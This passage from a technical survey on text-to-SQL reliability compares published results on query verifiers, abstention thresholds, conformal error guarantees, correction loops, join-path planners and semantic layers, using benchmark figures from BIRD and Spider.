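- Using the 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.662.
- Training the small model on a strong judge's written reasoning as well as its verdicts gave 0.564, worse than the 0.653 from verdicts alone.
- Training on Spider and testing on BIRD gave 0.672. Training on BIRD and testing on Spider gave 0.713.

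Richardson concludes that none of these worked and suggests that the verifiers learn surface patterns of particular schemas. The last result is a little better than that conclusion implies, because GPT-4o scored 0.712 on Spider, about the same as the small verifier trained on BIRD. Spider's plainly named databases may be easier to transfer to. Eight databases is also a small number to train on.

Other trained verifiers score in the same range on databases they haven't seen. GradeSQL, from *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026), also learns from labelled queries and is meant to pick the best of several candidates. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares GradeSQL with its own verifier, which uses 67 named features, including verdicts by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on parts of a query and details such as whether the query uses DISTINCT. On 1,521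 queries from 11 unseen BIRD databases, TraceSQL scored 0.645 and GradeSQL 0.583.

GradeSQL's score also varied a lot by database, from 0.633 on one about Formula 1 to 0.369 on one about superheroes, where it tended to score wrong queries above right ones. GradeSQL rejected 37% of BIRD's gold queries and TraceSQL rejected 40%. Some of those queries are faulty, but a system that acted on these verdicts would throw away many correct answers.

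TraceSQL shows which features it relies on, and the three with the most effect were the use of DISTINCT, LIMIT and aggregate functions. These may reflect patterns in BIRD's questions and its annotators' habits more than whether a query is right, which would help explain weak transfer.

HeroSQL, the validator in *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details*, is designed to give a small model more information about a query's structure. It converts the SQL into a logical plan, the sequence of filters, joins and aggregations that the database would carry out, and splits each step into a syntax tree. A neural network combines these into one representation and compares it with the question. The training data includes many nearly correct queries, made by taking correct queries from BIRD and Spider and making small edits that changed their results.

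They tested it with two very small language models underneath. The table gives AUROC.

| Test set | HeroSQL with Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | Qwen3 asked directly | HeroSQL with Gemma 3 (0.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.635 |
| Spider | 0.673 | 0.589 | 0.693 |
| EHRSQL (hospital records) | 0.695 | 0.589 | 0.659 |
| Spider 2.0 | 0.643 | 0.518 | 0.599 |

HeroSQL scores about as high on EHRSQL and Spider 2.0, which it didn't train on, as on BIRD and Spider. BIRD and Spider also keep their test databases separate from their training databases, so every row probably measures performance on unseen databases, and the similar scores are only weak evidence of good transfer. The scores are around the 0.66 that Richardson's trained verifiers reached.

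The paper also reports areas under the precision–recall curve, including 0.926 for HeroSQL on Spider 2.0. That measure depends on the proportion of queries that are wrong, and most were wrong on Spider 2.0. Asking Qwen3 directly scored 0.888, even though its AUROC was close to chance.

### Declining to answer

An imperfect verifier can still be useful if the system can abstain when the estimated chance of being correct is too low. The two measures of the outcome are coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

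Richardson split the 800 questions in half and used one half to find the score threshold at which the system answered the most questions while keeping the error rate under a target. Richardson then tested that threshold on the other half to estimate how it would perform on new questions.

| Target error among answers | Agreement among samples | All signals combined |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | no usable threshold | 9% answered, 14% wrong |
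| 30% | no usable threshold | 27% answered, 24% wrong |
| 40% | no usable threshold | 58% answered, 38% wrong |

In the middle row, the system answers about 108 of 400 test questions and gets 26 wrong. If it had answered all 400, about 220 would have been wrong. It declines 292, and if this half is typical, the model had the right query for nearly 100 of those. A verifier that ranked every correct query above every wrong one could have answered 59% of the questions at the same 24% error rate, so the best signal in the study achieved less than half the possible coverage.

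Agreement fails completely here because even the questions on which all the samples matched included too many wrong answers.

A threshold is easier to set if the score can be read as a probability. GPT-4o's raw scores were off by 32 percentage points on average, while the two combined judges' scores were off by 3. A trained verifier can be the better choice when labelled examples exist for the database. On familiar databases, Richardson's simple classifier answered 21% of questions at a 20% error target, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

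The Google verifiers show the same trade with a better generator, which was right on 73% of questions. Suppose it receives 100 questions:

| Check before answering | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Direct critique | 68 | 21 | 11 |
| Synthetic execution | 57 | 15 | 28 |
| All three must accept | 49 | 10 | 41 |

With all three checks, the system gives 17 fewer wrong answers but also 24 fewer right ones. The checks are worth using if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for a figure that goes into the shop's accounts, but it may not be for a casual look at last week's orders.

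Declined questions can also go to a person. Liu, Wu and Fang accepted a verdict automatically only when GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus all agreed, which happened for 90% of the disputed sample. Kappa was 0.79 on those cases, compared with 0.73 when the majority decided every case. When GPT-4o-mini also had to agree, the share of automatic verdicts fell to 29%, because this weak judge disagreed so often. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts, GPT-5.4-mini was right in 142 of 154 cases.

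### Guaranteed error rates

Some abstention methods come with a mathematical guarantee. The usual one, conformal risk control, limits the chance of returning a wrong answer to below a chosen level. Declined questions count as harmless, so a 10% guarantee means at most 10 wrong answers per 100 questions asked, which can be more than 10% of the questions answered.

The method needs a set of n calibration questions whose correct answers are known. It lowers the confidence threshold as far as it can while keeping

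(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of wrong answers the system would give on the calibration questions and α is the promised level. With 254 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the system may give up to 24 wrong answers. The promise then holds, on average, for new questions drawn in the same way as the calibration questions, whatever model wrote the SQL.

A guarantee of this kind can be very conservative when the generator is weak. Richardson calculated a related guarantee that took effect only at the 40% target, where it allowed the system to answer 16% of questions.

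A more serious problem is that "wrong" means whatever the calibration labels count as wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (*Certified Against Which Oracle?*, 2026) tested this on 508 reworded Spider questions with four models specialised in SQL. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the confidence score was the share of queries in the largest group with the same result. Following common practice, the researchers labelled answers by comparing them with the gold result on the benchmark's single database, and set α at 10%.

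They then measured the error rate at that threshold with two other sets of labels. One came from the test suites of Zhong and colleagues, which compare the queries on many databases. The other came from two SQL experts, who judged every answer from two of the models without seeing the gold queries.

| Model | Benchmark's own database (%) | Test suite (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
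| Kwai-32B | 9.8 | 20.3 | 17.2 |

By the experts' judgement, a system with a 10% guarantee gave wrong answers to between a sixth and a fifth of the questions.

Stricter automatic labels don't fix this, because they repeat the errors in the gold queries. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The gold query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns the number counts as wrong on any of the databases. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that the test suite accepted, and only about 37% of those it rejected.

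Liu, Qiao and colleagues also calibrated on nine of the benchmark's databases and tested on the other ten, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. By the benchmark's own labels, the error rate stayed between 8.9% and 11.0%. On Spider, at least, faulty labels were a far bigger problem than the change of database. Spider's databases are small and plainly named, so the result may not hold for a company's data warehouse.

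BIRD's labels have the same weakness, and Richardson's 24% error rate is measured against BIRD's gold queries. The true rate could be lower, because many of those queries cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Measuring the error rate reliably on a particular database takes a few hundred questions about it with human-checked answers. Liu, Wu and Fang hand-label a new set whenever the schema or the judging model changes.

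## Does sending a query back for correction fix it?

A verifier that rejects a query leaves the user without an answer. To supply one, a model has to write the query it failed to write the first time. Many text-to-SQL systems try to do both jobs, detecting the error and repairing it, in a correction loop:

1. A model writes a query.
2. The system runs the query or passes it to a verifier.
3. If something looks wrong, the system sends the query back with feedback, such as an error message, the rows that came back or a description of the suspected fault.
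4. A model rewrites the query, and the loop returns to step 2 until the query passes or the system reaches its limit of rounds.

The loop can also do harm, because a false alarm sends a correct query back for rewriting. Suppose a system answers a share p of questions correctly, and the loop fixes a share a of its wrong queries and breaks a share b of its correct ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)·a − p·b

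and the loop stops helping once p reaches a/(a + b). With a = 20% and b = 5%, a system that was right half the time improves from 50% to 57.5%, but one that was right 90% of the time falls to 87.5%. It had fewer wrong queries to fix and more correct ones to break.

### Asking the model to look again

The simplest method is to give the model its own query and ask for a review. Richardson did this once for each of the 800 BIRD questions, with GPT-4o-mini as both writer and reviewer. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, a net gain of about 14 correct answers. The model reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries, although more than half of them were wrong.

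Shen and colleagues compared five basic repair methods from published systems on the BIRD queries that GPT-3.5 had written for MAC-SQL. Of these queries, 690 were wrong and about 650 were correct. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above.

| Queries sent back | Feedback | Fixed | Broken | Net gain | Accuracy at which the loop stops helping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
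| Those that fail to run, return no rows or return a NULL | error message | 75 | 4 | 71 | 95 |
| All | none | 140 | 47 | 93 | 74 |
| All | the query's result | 148 | 49 | 99 | 74 |
| All | the result and the column's valid values | 161 | 53 | 108 | 74 |
| All | none, then a second round on highest/lowest questions | 137 | 55 | 82 | 70 |

The repair methods fixed between 10.9% and 23.3% of the wrong queries. The four that rewrote every query broke about one correct query for every three wrong ones they fixed. Repair took 1.4 to 5.1 seconds per query, compared with about 1.3 seconds to write the original query.

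Accurate feedback can still lead a model to break a correct query. One such query counted club members living in the state of Maryland. The feedback included the fact that the value "Maryland" appears in the city column, so the model moved the filter to that column and got the wrong answer.

The first method broke few queries because it acts only on visible symptoms. It flagged 47% of the wrong queries and fixed fewer than a quarter of those. Correct queries can also show these symptoms. In the shop example, the correct list of what each customer's orders are worth has a NULL for Ben, so the method would send the query back. The easiest way to remove the NULL is an inner join, which drops Ben from the list.

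A loop that corrects only queries that fail to run can't make a correct query wrong. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 1.2 to 3.7 points on BIRD from such a loop. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the loop reduced the number of queries that failed to run from 116 to 24, but accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, or about 26 questions. Most of the queries that the loop got running therefore returned a wrong answer.

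Shen and colleagues also measured the correction steps built into four published systems, in ten combinations of system, model and benchmark. Together these steps fixed 424 queries and broke 250. DIN-SQL's step, which has the model check every query, fixed 61 on BIRD and broke 113.

### Feedback that describes the fault

Four systems give the model more specific feedback. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) gives it a list of error types to use in diagnosing the query. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to name the error. PV-SQL (Tian and Zhang) checks the query for what the question's wording calls for. GBV-SQL (Chen and colleagues) translates the query back into words and compares the result with the question.

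The table shows execution accuracy with and without each correction step.

| System | Writing model | Test questions | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL-of-Thought | Claude 3 Opus | first 100 of Spider | 85 | 95 |
| ErrorLLM | GPT-4o | BIRD | 55.9 | 66.2 |
| PV-SQL | GPT-4o | BIRD | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| GBV-SQL | DeepSeek-V3 | BIRD | 61.8 | 63.2 |

In SQL-of-Thought, one agent reads the failed query alongside a list of 31 error types, including missing joins, extra tables and missing GROUP BY clauses. It writes a correction plan, and a second agent uses the plan to rewrite the query.

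The ten-point gain is probably out of reach in ordinary use. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the system compares each result with the benchmark's correct answer and starts the loop if the two differ, so it catches every wrong result and never changes a correct query. A diagram in the same paper shows the loop starting only when a query fails to run. That can't account for the gain, because 95% to 99% of the queries ran, leaving at most five failures in a hundred, yet the loop added ten correct answers with Claude 3 Opus and fifteen with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-5 it added four. The hundred questions also probably cover only two or three databases, since Spider's development set has about 50 questions for each.

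Chaturvedi and colleagues tried some variants that failed. When they used a separate repair agent for each type of error, the agents' edits conflicted and the merged SQL was incoherent. Accuracy fell when they added special rules for JOIN and other clauses to the prompts, and also when they kept a history of earlier attempts. *MIRA* (2026) describes a similar risk with lessons stored from past corrections. One lesson can mix unrelated repairs, and giving it to a model can break queries that were already right.

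### Training a model to name the error

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model that only detects errors. They added a special token to its vocabulary for each of 12 error types, such as a missing table, plus one for "no error", and restricted its output to those tokens. Some training examples were correct queries with a known fault inserted. Others were real wrong queries, which they kept only if another model could name the fault and repair it. GPT-4o then receives the named errors, finds the part of the query each one concerns, and rewrites the query. Its instructions put missing tables first because they can cause other errors.

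Hong and colleagues compared this with the self-correction prompt from DIN-SQL. Their published rates allow a rough estimate of how each affected GPT-4o's 1,534 BIRD queries, 677 of which were wrong.

| | DIN-SQL's prompt | ErrorLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries flagged | 205 | 516 |
| Wrong queries fixed | 162 | 278 |
| Correct queries flagged | 126 | 128 |
| Correct queries broken | about 126 | about 119 |
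| Net gain | 36 | 159 |

When a model is told that a correct query contains an error, it nearly always changes the answer. ErrorLLM raised about as many false alarms as the prompt did but found two and a half times as many wrong queries.

By these figures, ErrorLLM fixes 41% of wrong queries and breaks 14% of correct ones, so it should stop helping once the original system's accuracy reaches about 75%. Hong and colleagues also applied it to a stronger system, OpenSearch-SQL, which scored 71.4% on BIRD. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, or 14 questions, and fell slightly on the hardest questions. Three other repair methods lowered the same system's score by 2.6 to 10.1 points.

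The best systems now score around 80% on BIRD, and none of the three systems tested there started from a score that high. A newer model would probably detect errors and rewrite queries better than GPT-4o did, so a correction loop would keep helping at higher starting scores. Some of BIRD's gold queries are also wrong, so a change can be counted as a fix when it repeats an annotator's mistake.

### Checking the question's words against the SQL

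In PV-SQL, the model runs up to five small queries to see what the data looks like before it writes a query to answer the question. In the paper's example, a question about late orders from California, the model learns from these that the database stores the state as "CA" and that an order is late if its shipping date falls after the required date, neither of which it could learn from the schema alone.

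After the model writes its SQL, a program matches phrases in the question to constructs the query should contain. "How many" calls for COUNT, "top 3" for ORDER BY with LIMIT 3, and "unique" for DISTINCT or GROUP BY. If a construct is missing, the system sends the query back with a message naming that construct.

These checks test only whether a construct is present. The shop owner asked for the total value of each customer's orders, and the word "total" means the query should contain a SUM. The query that joined order_lines and credited Ana with 350 contains one, so it passes. The query that adds up payments passes for the same reason. None of the ten kinds of check covers joins or aliases.

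One rule could even cause an error, because as published it requires AVG when a question uses the word "average". A BIRD question about a school whose average writing score is 499 needs no AVG, since the stored column already holds the average. The rule would reject the correct query and push the model toward the needless aggregation described earlier. Such cases must be rare, because 99.4% of BIRD's gold queries pass all the checks.

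GPT-4o alone scored 52.2% in these tests. The score rose to 61.8% with a look at the data, 62.1% with the repair loop, and 65.1% with both. Each addition alone gives most of the combined gain, so the two may be fixing many of the same queries.

When Tian and Zhang used GPT-4o instead of the program to verify queries, accuracy on BIRD fell to 59.1%, lower than with no repair. It was also lower than with no repair on BIRD's 500-question subset and, by a negligible margin, on Spider. GPT-4o had written the queries too, so this directly tested one model as both writer and critic.

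The checklist method is also limited, even with an ideal checklist. Tian and Zhang took the queries that PV-SQL still got wrong and gave the loop a checklist drawn from the gold queries, and it fixed 15.7% of the failures.

### Translating the query back

In GBV-SQL, DeepSeek-V3 writes the query, explains in words how it works, compares the explanation with the question and revises the query if the two don't match. The model then receives the results of both versions and chooses one, so it can discard a bad rewrite. Because the same model does every step, it can misread the question the same way when it writes the query and when it checks the explanation.

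This step added 1.4 points on BIRD, or about 22 questions. A simpler step added 3.6 points by removing unrequested columns and formatting and sending back queries whose result was empty, zero or NULL. Part of that gain comes from the benchmark's scoring, which fails a query for a single extra column.

Chen and colleagues also repaired the BIRD labels they judged faulty. The full system scored 90.4% on the repaired labels, but they give no score on those labels for the version without back-translation, so the 1.4-point difference might be larger or smaller with correct labels.

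### Rules built on one set of databases

Shen and colleagues used their error categories to build a repair system, MapleDoctor. It looks for specific symptoms, applies a fixed correction where only one is plausible, and otherwise gives a model a description of the fault to repair. On the BIRD queries that had supplied many of the categories, it fixed 131 and broke 8, a net gain of 123, compared with 108 for the best basic method.

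On ten other BIRD databases, again with GPT-3.5, MapleDoctor fixed 97 queries and broke 21, for a net gain of 76. Simply returning every query to the model with its result gave a net gain of 75. On a benchmark of scientific databases, with the newer open model Qwen3-14B, MapleDoctor gained 8 queries and returning the results gained 24.

The rules kept a clear lead with some other models, such as CodeLlama on the ten BIRD databases (103 against 72). But the results with GPT-3.5 suggest that part of MapleDoctor's original advantage came from testing it on the databases its rules were built from.

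### Joins, grouping and aliases

None of the papers on the four feedback systems reports separate repair rates for joins, grouping or aliases. ErrorLLM's figures by error type cover only detection. Using GPT-4o's labels for three broad causes of error, Tian and Zhang report that PV-SQL reduced misreadings of the database by 42%, badly written SQL by 19% and misreadings of the question by 6%.

Shen and colleagues come closest, because they relabelled MAC-SQL's queries after each of the five basic repairs. The table shows three of the methods. The counts after repair include errors the repair introduced, so they show the net change in each error type, not the share of errors fixed.

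| Error label | Before | Only queries with visible symptoms | All queries, no feedback | All queries, with results and valid values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column attributed to a table that lacks it | 70 | 22 | 43 | 33 |
| Wrong choice of tables | 87 | 71 | 67 | 64 |
| Unrelated columns compared | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong one of several related columns compared | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong aggregation structure | 10 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
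| Wrong thing counted | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Missing DISTINCT | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Unclassifiable | 274 | 270 | 296 | 275 |

Errors that attribute a column to the wrong table, including some alias mistakes, improved most. The database rejects these queries with a message that names the column, which the model can use to correct the query. If a query with a swapped alias still runs, it produces no error message, and the results table doesn't count such cases separately.

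Wrong table choices, a category that includes both missing and unneeded tables, fell by only about a quarter at best. There were too few grouping and join-key errors to estimate a repair rate. Missing DISTINCTs increased under two of the methods.

When no foreign key connects the two columns in a join, MapleDoctor runs a small query and reports an error if the columns share no values. All three join errors of this kind in its test set disappeared. But the check would miss the worst of the shop's faulty queries, which matched order numbers to customer numbers, because both columns contain 1, 2 and 3.

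The only direct measurement for over-joining comes from an SQLens experiment in which a model rewrote MAC-SQL's flagged queries. The feedback was about as specific as possible, since it gave the model the tables to use, but the rewrite still failed for about three-quarters of the wrong queries.

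## How much do planners and fixed join rules reduce these errors?

A correction loop lets the model choose the joins, then checks for errors. A planner instead chooses the join path, and sometimes more of the query, before or separately from writing the SQL, so the model only has to identify the tables or columns the question concerns. People can also make some choices in advance, for example by defining the shop's revenue once and requiring every query to use that definition.

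### The schema as a graph

Draw each table as a point and each foreign key as a line between two points. The shop has five points and four lines:

- customers – orders
- orders – order_lines
- orders – payments
- order_lines – products

A join path is then a route along the lines. To answer "Which products has Ana bought?", the query has to connect customers to products. A program can search outward from customers, one line at a time. One step reaches orders, two steps reach order_lines and payments, and three reach products. The shortest path is customers, orders, order_lines, products, which includes the two linking tables that the question doesn't mention.

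Some questions require joining more than two tables. For example, "What has each customer bought, and how much have they paid?" needs customers, products and payments. A Steiner tree is the set of lines with the lowest total weight that connects a chosen set of points, and it may pass through points outside that set. If every line has a weight of 1, the tree for this question uses all four lines, for a total weight of 4, and adds orders and order_lines.

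The shop's graph has only one route between any two tables, so the planner can't pick a wrong one. Suppose the shop adds a wishlists table, which holds a customer_id and a product_id for each product a customer has saved for later. Customers and products are then two lines apart through wishlists and three through orders. If the question is what Ana has bought, taking the shortest path leads to a query that lists what she has saved. The query runs, and nothing in the graph distinguishes saving a product from buying it.

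For the Jesenik question from BIRD's bank database, the shortest join path uses the client's own district, which matches the gold query but arguably not the question.

One remedy is to lower the weights of joins to tables that the model marks as likely links. If it marks order_lines, and the two joins that touch that table drop from 1 to, say, 0.25, the route through orders totals 1.5 and beats the wishlist route, which totals 2. The choice of route then depends partly on the model again.

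The correct join tree doesn't specify an inner or a left join, so Ben can still be missing from the results. It also doesn't prevent fan-out, so a query that follows the correct tree for customers, products and payments can still inflate the payments total.

### Picking the tables by shortest path

Safdarian, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *SchemaGraphSQL*, split the work between one model call and a search of the graph:

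1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the question and the schema. It names the source tables, whose columns the question filters on, and the destination tables, whose columns the answer returns. For the question about Ana these would be customers and products.
2. A program lists every shortest path between each source and each destination. If several paths tie, it keeps them all.
3. The program merges these paths into one set of tables.
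4. A model writes the SQL from those tables alone.

The planner limits which tables the model can use but doesn't write the joins, so the model can still match the wrong keys or choose the wrong join type.

The table gives execution accuracy, in percent, on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. The similarity search picks tables whose names and columns are close in meaning to the question, without using a graph.

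| Model writing the SQL | Whole schema | Similarity search | SchemaGraphSQL | Exactly the gold query's tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 23.0 | 26.7 | 29.0 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 34.0 | 39.9 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 41.7 | 47.2 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.5 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 64.4 |

The planner added 6 to 12 points compared with using the whole schema, but much of that gain comes from pruning alone. Similarity search by itself gave Gemini 6.9 of its 11.4 points. The remaining 2 to 7 points, depending on the model, combine the effects of the path search and of having Gemini choose the end tables. Separating these effects would require generating SQL from a table list that Gemini made without the graph, which the researchers didn't do.

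When Gemini listed the needed tables by itself, it found 89.9% of them (recall), and 91.8% of the tables it listed were needed (precision). Adding the path search raised recall to 95.7% and lowered precision to 86.2%. The search more than halved the number of missing tables but increased the number of unneeded ones. The share of questions with exactly the right set of tables barely changed, from 75.9% to 76.6%.

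So this planner mainly repairs missing links and does little for a model that joins too many tables. It would give more tables to the small fine-tuned models that join whatever the prompt contains. Safdarian and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which a second model call chose among the candidate paths. It chose exactly the right set of tables more often (78.3%), but Gemini's SQL accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.5%, so missing tables seem to do more harm than extra ones with this planner.

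Given exactly the tables in the gold query, Gemini still answered only 64% of the questions correctly. SchemaGraphSQL came within 1.5 points of that accuracy, so on BIRD, at least, better table selection could improve this model's results only slightly.

Safdarian and colleagues list as a limitation that their method treats all join paths equally. In the wishlist example, this would lead the program to give the SQL-writing model only the customers, wishlists and products tables, so the model couldn't join through orders even if it understood the question.

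### Compiling every join

*LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model fills in a plan instead of writing SQL. The plan works like a form, with fixed options for the output columns, aggregates, filters, grouping and sorting. The model, built on OmniSQL-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model trained to write SQL, reads the question and schema once to fill it in. A compiler, an ordinary program, then turns the plan into SQL.

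The compiler builds every join. It collects the tables whose columns appear in the plan and finds the tree with the lowest total weight that connects them. A foreign key declared in the schema has a weight of 1, a key that the program inferred has a higher weight, and a key that the model hinted at has a lower weight. The plan can also require up to two tables whose columns the query doesn't use. In one example from a film database, a question links films to actors, which are connected through a table called characters. Nothing in the question refers to that table, but the plan lists it as required, so the compiler joins through it.

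The system compiles up to 32 plans per question and runs them. A second trained component then scores each query and picks one. On a separate set of 796 questions, the first plan alone was right 49.1% of the time, and choosing among 32 raised this to 59.1%.

LuthorSQL does not let the model write the joins or any other part of the SQL. It scored 59.4% on BIRD's development questions, compared with 62.6% for OmniSQL-7B, which writes SQL freely.

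The loss comes almost entirely from questions the plan format can't express. For 1,297 of the 1,534 questions (84.6%), some plan compiles to a query that returns the gold result. An earlier version of the system, with nearly the same overall score, did about as well as OmniSQL on those questions. On the other 237, it got 14.8% right and OmniSQL got 35.9%, which accounts for 50 of the 54 questions separating the two systems.

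Compiled joins gave no visible gain in accuracy, even for queries that fitted the form. This is limited evidence against planners, because the comparison changes the whole way of producing a query. A test of the joins alone would use the same plans and let the model write only the JOIN clauses.

The 84.6% comes from translating BIRD's gold queries into plans and checking the compiled results. The researchers attribute the failures to unusual expressions, filter values that the system couldn't find, and nested queries, and they don't mention join paths. A minimum-weight join tree with a few hints therefore seems to be enough for most of BIRD's joins. However, a plan made from a gold query can carry the right hints, and the model might not find the same path by itself.

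Grouping errors remain even with planners and fixed join rules. Memon and colleagues read 84 cases in which an earlier version of their system had the right query among its candidates but chose another. The errors they could classify included counting at the wrong grain, returning the wrong columns, and omitting filters and joins or getting them wrong.

A stronger model may not need this help. Claude Opus 5.5, as an agent that could run queries on the database, wrote its own joins and scored 84.0% on the same BIRD questions. With LuthorSQL's candidates in its prompt it scored 84.5%, a difference well within chance. Opus may have memorised part of BIRD, since about a fifth of its answers matched the text of the gold query. On the 796 other questions, the candidates raised the scores of five weaker agents by 2.5 to 4.3 points, though only one of the gains was clearly larger than the variation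 between databases.

### A flat schema and a five-table limit

*UNJOIN* (Ganesan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) postpones the joins. A program merges all the columns into one imaginary table, with names such as customers.name and orders.total. The model first writes a query on this table without joins, then rewrites it for the real tables and adds the joins. Because the model still chooses the join path itself, this is more a way of ordering its work than a fixed rule.

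The tests covered only questions that need more than one table, 443 from Spider and 1,095 from BIRD. On Spider, GPT-4o answered 76.1% correctly with the method, compared with 63.1% when it reasoned step by step over the original schema. Llama 3.3 rose only from 75.3% to 77.1%, and it fell to 69.6% with a version of the method that did everything in one prompt. On BIRD, GPT-4o reached 51.7% with the method, below the 54.3% reached by RSL-SQL, an existing system that links the schema in both directions and corrects its own queries.

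In a variant without the second step, GPT-4o wrote the final query directly from the flat schema. Only 14.6% of its Spider queries ran, and 11.7% were correct. The flat schema often made tables easier to find (Llama's recall rose from 41% to 74%), but it omits the links between them. It also doesn't define what a row represents. A row of the flat shop table is neither an order nor a payment, so the model has to decide what to count when it adds the joins back.

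*DRL* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses a simpler rule that needs no model call. A program picks up to three tables that share words with the question, adds every table one foreign key away, and stops at five tables. If it starts from customers and products, one step adds orders and order_lines, which completes the joins needed to find what Ana bought. A path with three linking tables would be missing the middle one.

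The rule takes less than a millisecond for nearly all questions, and it cut the average schema text from 1,720 bytes, in an ordinary hint, to 574. Its effect on accuracy is unknown because the paper tested the models with schema hints written beforehand, not with the program's selection. In those tests, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored 52% to 53% on the paper's 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 80.6% of simple lookups right and 39.5% of the questions that needed several joins.

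The paper is also useful for two bugs that the team found in its own code:

- The program that built the graph merged six schemas by table name. Names such as claims and accounts occurred in more than one schema, and the later table overwrote the earlier. The banking schema lost 32 of its 177 tables this way.
- A clean-up step stripped aliases from join conditions. It turned c.customer_id = o.customer_id into customer_id = customer_id, which PostgreSQL rejects as ambiguous. In a sample of the questions, 56% to 60% of the models' queries ran before the repair and 93% to 98% after it.

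A model makes such mistakes occasionally, but a faulty rule repeats them in every query it applies to. However, an engineer only has to find and fix the rule once.

### Joins and metrics defined in advance

A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions of business terms, metrics and permitted joins that a query must go through. The shop's layer might define revenue as the sum of orders.total with one row per order, and permit a join from orders to customers. For "revenue by customer", the model only has to request the metric "revenue" and the category "customer", and the layer writes the SQL. The layer rejects a request for revenue by product, because an order's total doesn't belong to any one of its products. A model writing SQL directly might join order_lines and report figures that add up to 380.

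Snowflake has a similar rule that a query may sum only columns from the most detailed table in a join. If the keys are declared correctly, the rule prevents a sum from counting any row twice, but the query may still sum the wrong column.

Definitions can also be given to the model as plain text in the prompt, though nothing forces the model to follow them. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, a company that sells a semantic layer, tested this in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (April 2026). Three models answered 99 questions about a retail database with 25 tables, once with the schema alone and once with an added document of about 9,000 characters. The document explains which sales table to use for which question, how to calculate each metric, which keys to join on and what the odd codes mean. Each model had one attempt per question in each setup. The table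 gives numbers of questions.

| Model | Right with the schema alone | Right with the document | Wrong answers it fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | 67 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 68 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 68 | 27 | 4 |

The document fixed about half of the wrong answers, and the three models ended up about equally accurate. One recurring error involved the grain of the inventory table, which holds a stock count for every product, store and day. Models without the document added the counts across days, so their totals were around a thousand times too high. The document also helped models use the right metric formulas and choose between two sales tables. Rumiantsau and Fokeev don't report join errors separately.

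The gain is probably larger than a company would see. The questions deliberately include many that depend on the database's peculiarities, which the document explains. The document's author knew the data but, according to the paper, had not seen the questions in their final form. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also mention an internal experiment in which an agent that had to look up equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than with the schema alone.

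dbt Labs, which sells a layer of the enforced kind, tests it on 11 questions about an insurance company. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of them need joins that the layer cannot express. The layer scores 0% on these in every year and with every model, as dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% on them by writing SQL directly, according to TextQL, a competitor that cites dbt Labs' data.

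dbt Labs then added tables that brought those questions within reach. On the rearranged data, Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% writing SQL directly and 98.2% through the layer, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 84.1% and 100%, in the summary by Rumiantsau and Fokeev. Direct SQL on the original tables had reached 64.5%, a figure quoted by Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*. If these figures are comparable, rearranging the tables helped more than the layer did.

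A semantic layer also changes the kind of failure. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), who both work at dbt Labs, stress in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* that the layer usually refuses when it fails, while direct SQL tends to return a confident wrong number. For the shop's accounts, a refusal is clearly better. Execution accuracy scores both as zero, so benchmarks understate this advantage.

Views are a third way to fix joins. A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table. CoeusBI, a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, has the model query views instead of joining tables. The shop could keep a view with one row per order, showing the customer's name and the total. The model could then sum the totals without a join and get 180. But if the view also included order lines, it would contain the fan-out. The person who builds the view still has to get the join right, and doing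 so once prevents the error for everyone who uses the view.

Anthropic (2026), describing its internal data analysis, writes that wide tables of this kind often lead to overlapping views with inconsistent definitions as a business grows. However, restricting users to a small approved set of views leaves many of the less common questions unanswered.

### Descriptions against past queries

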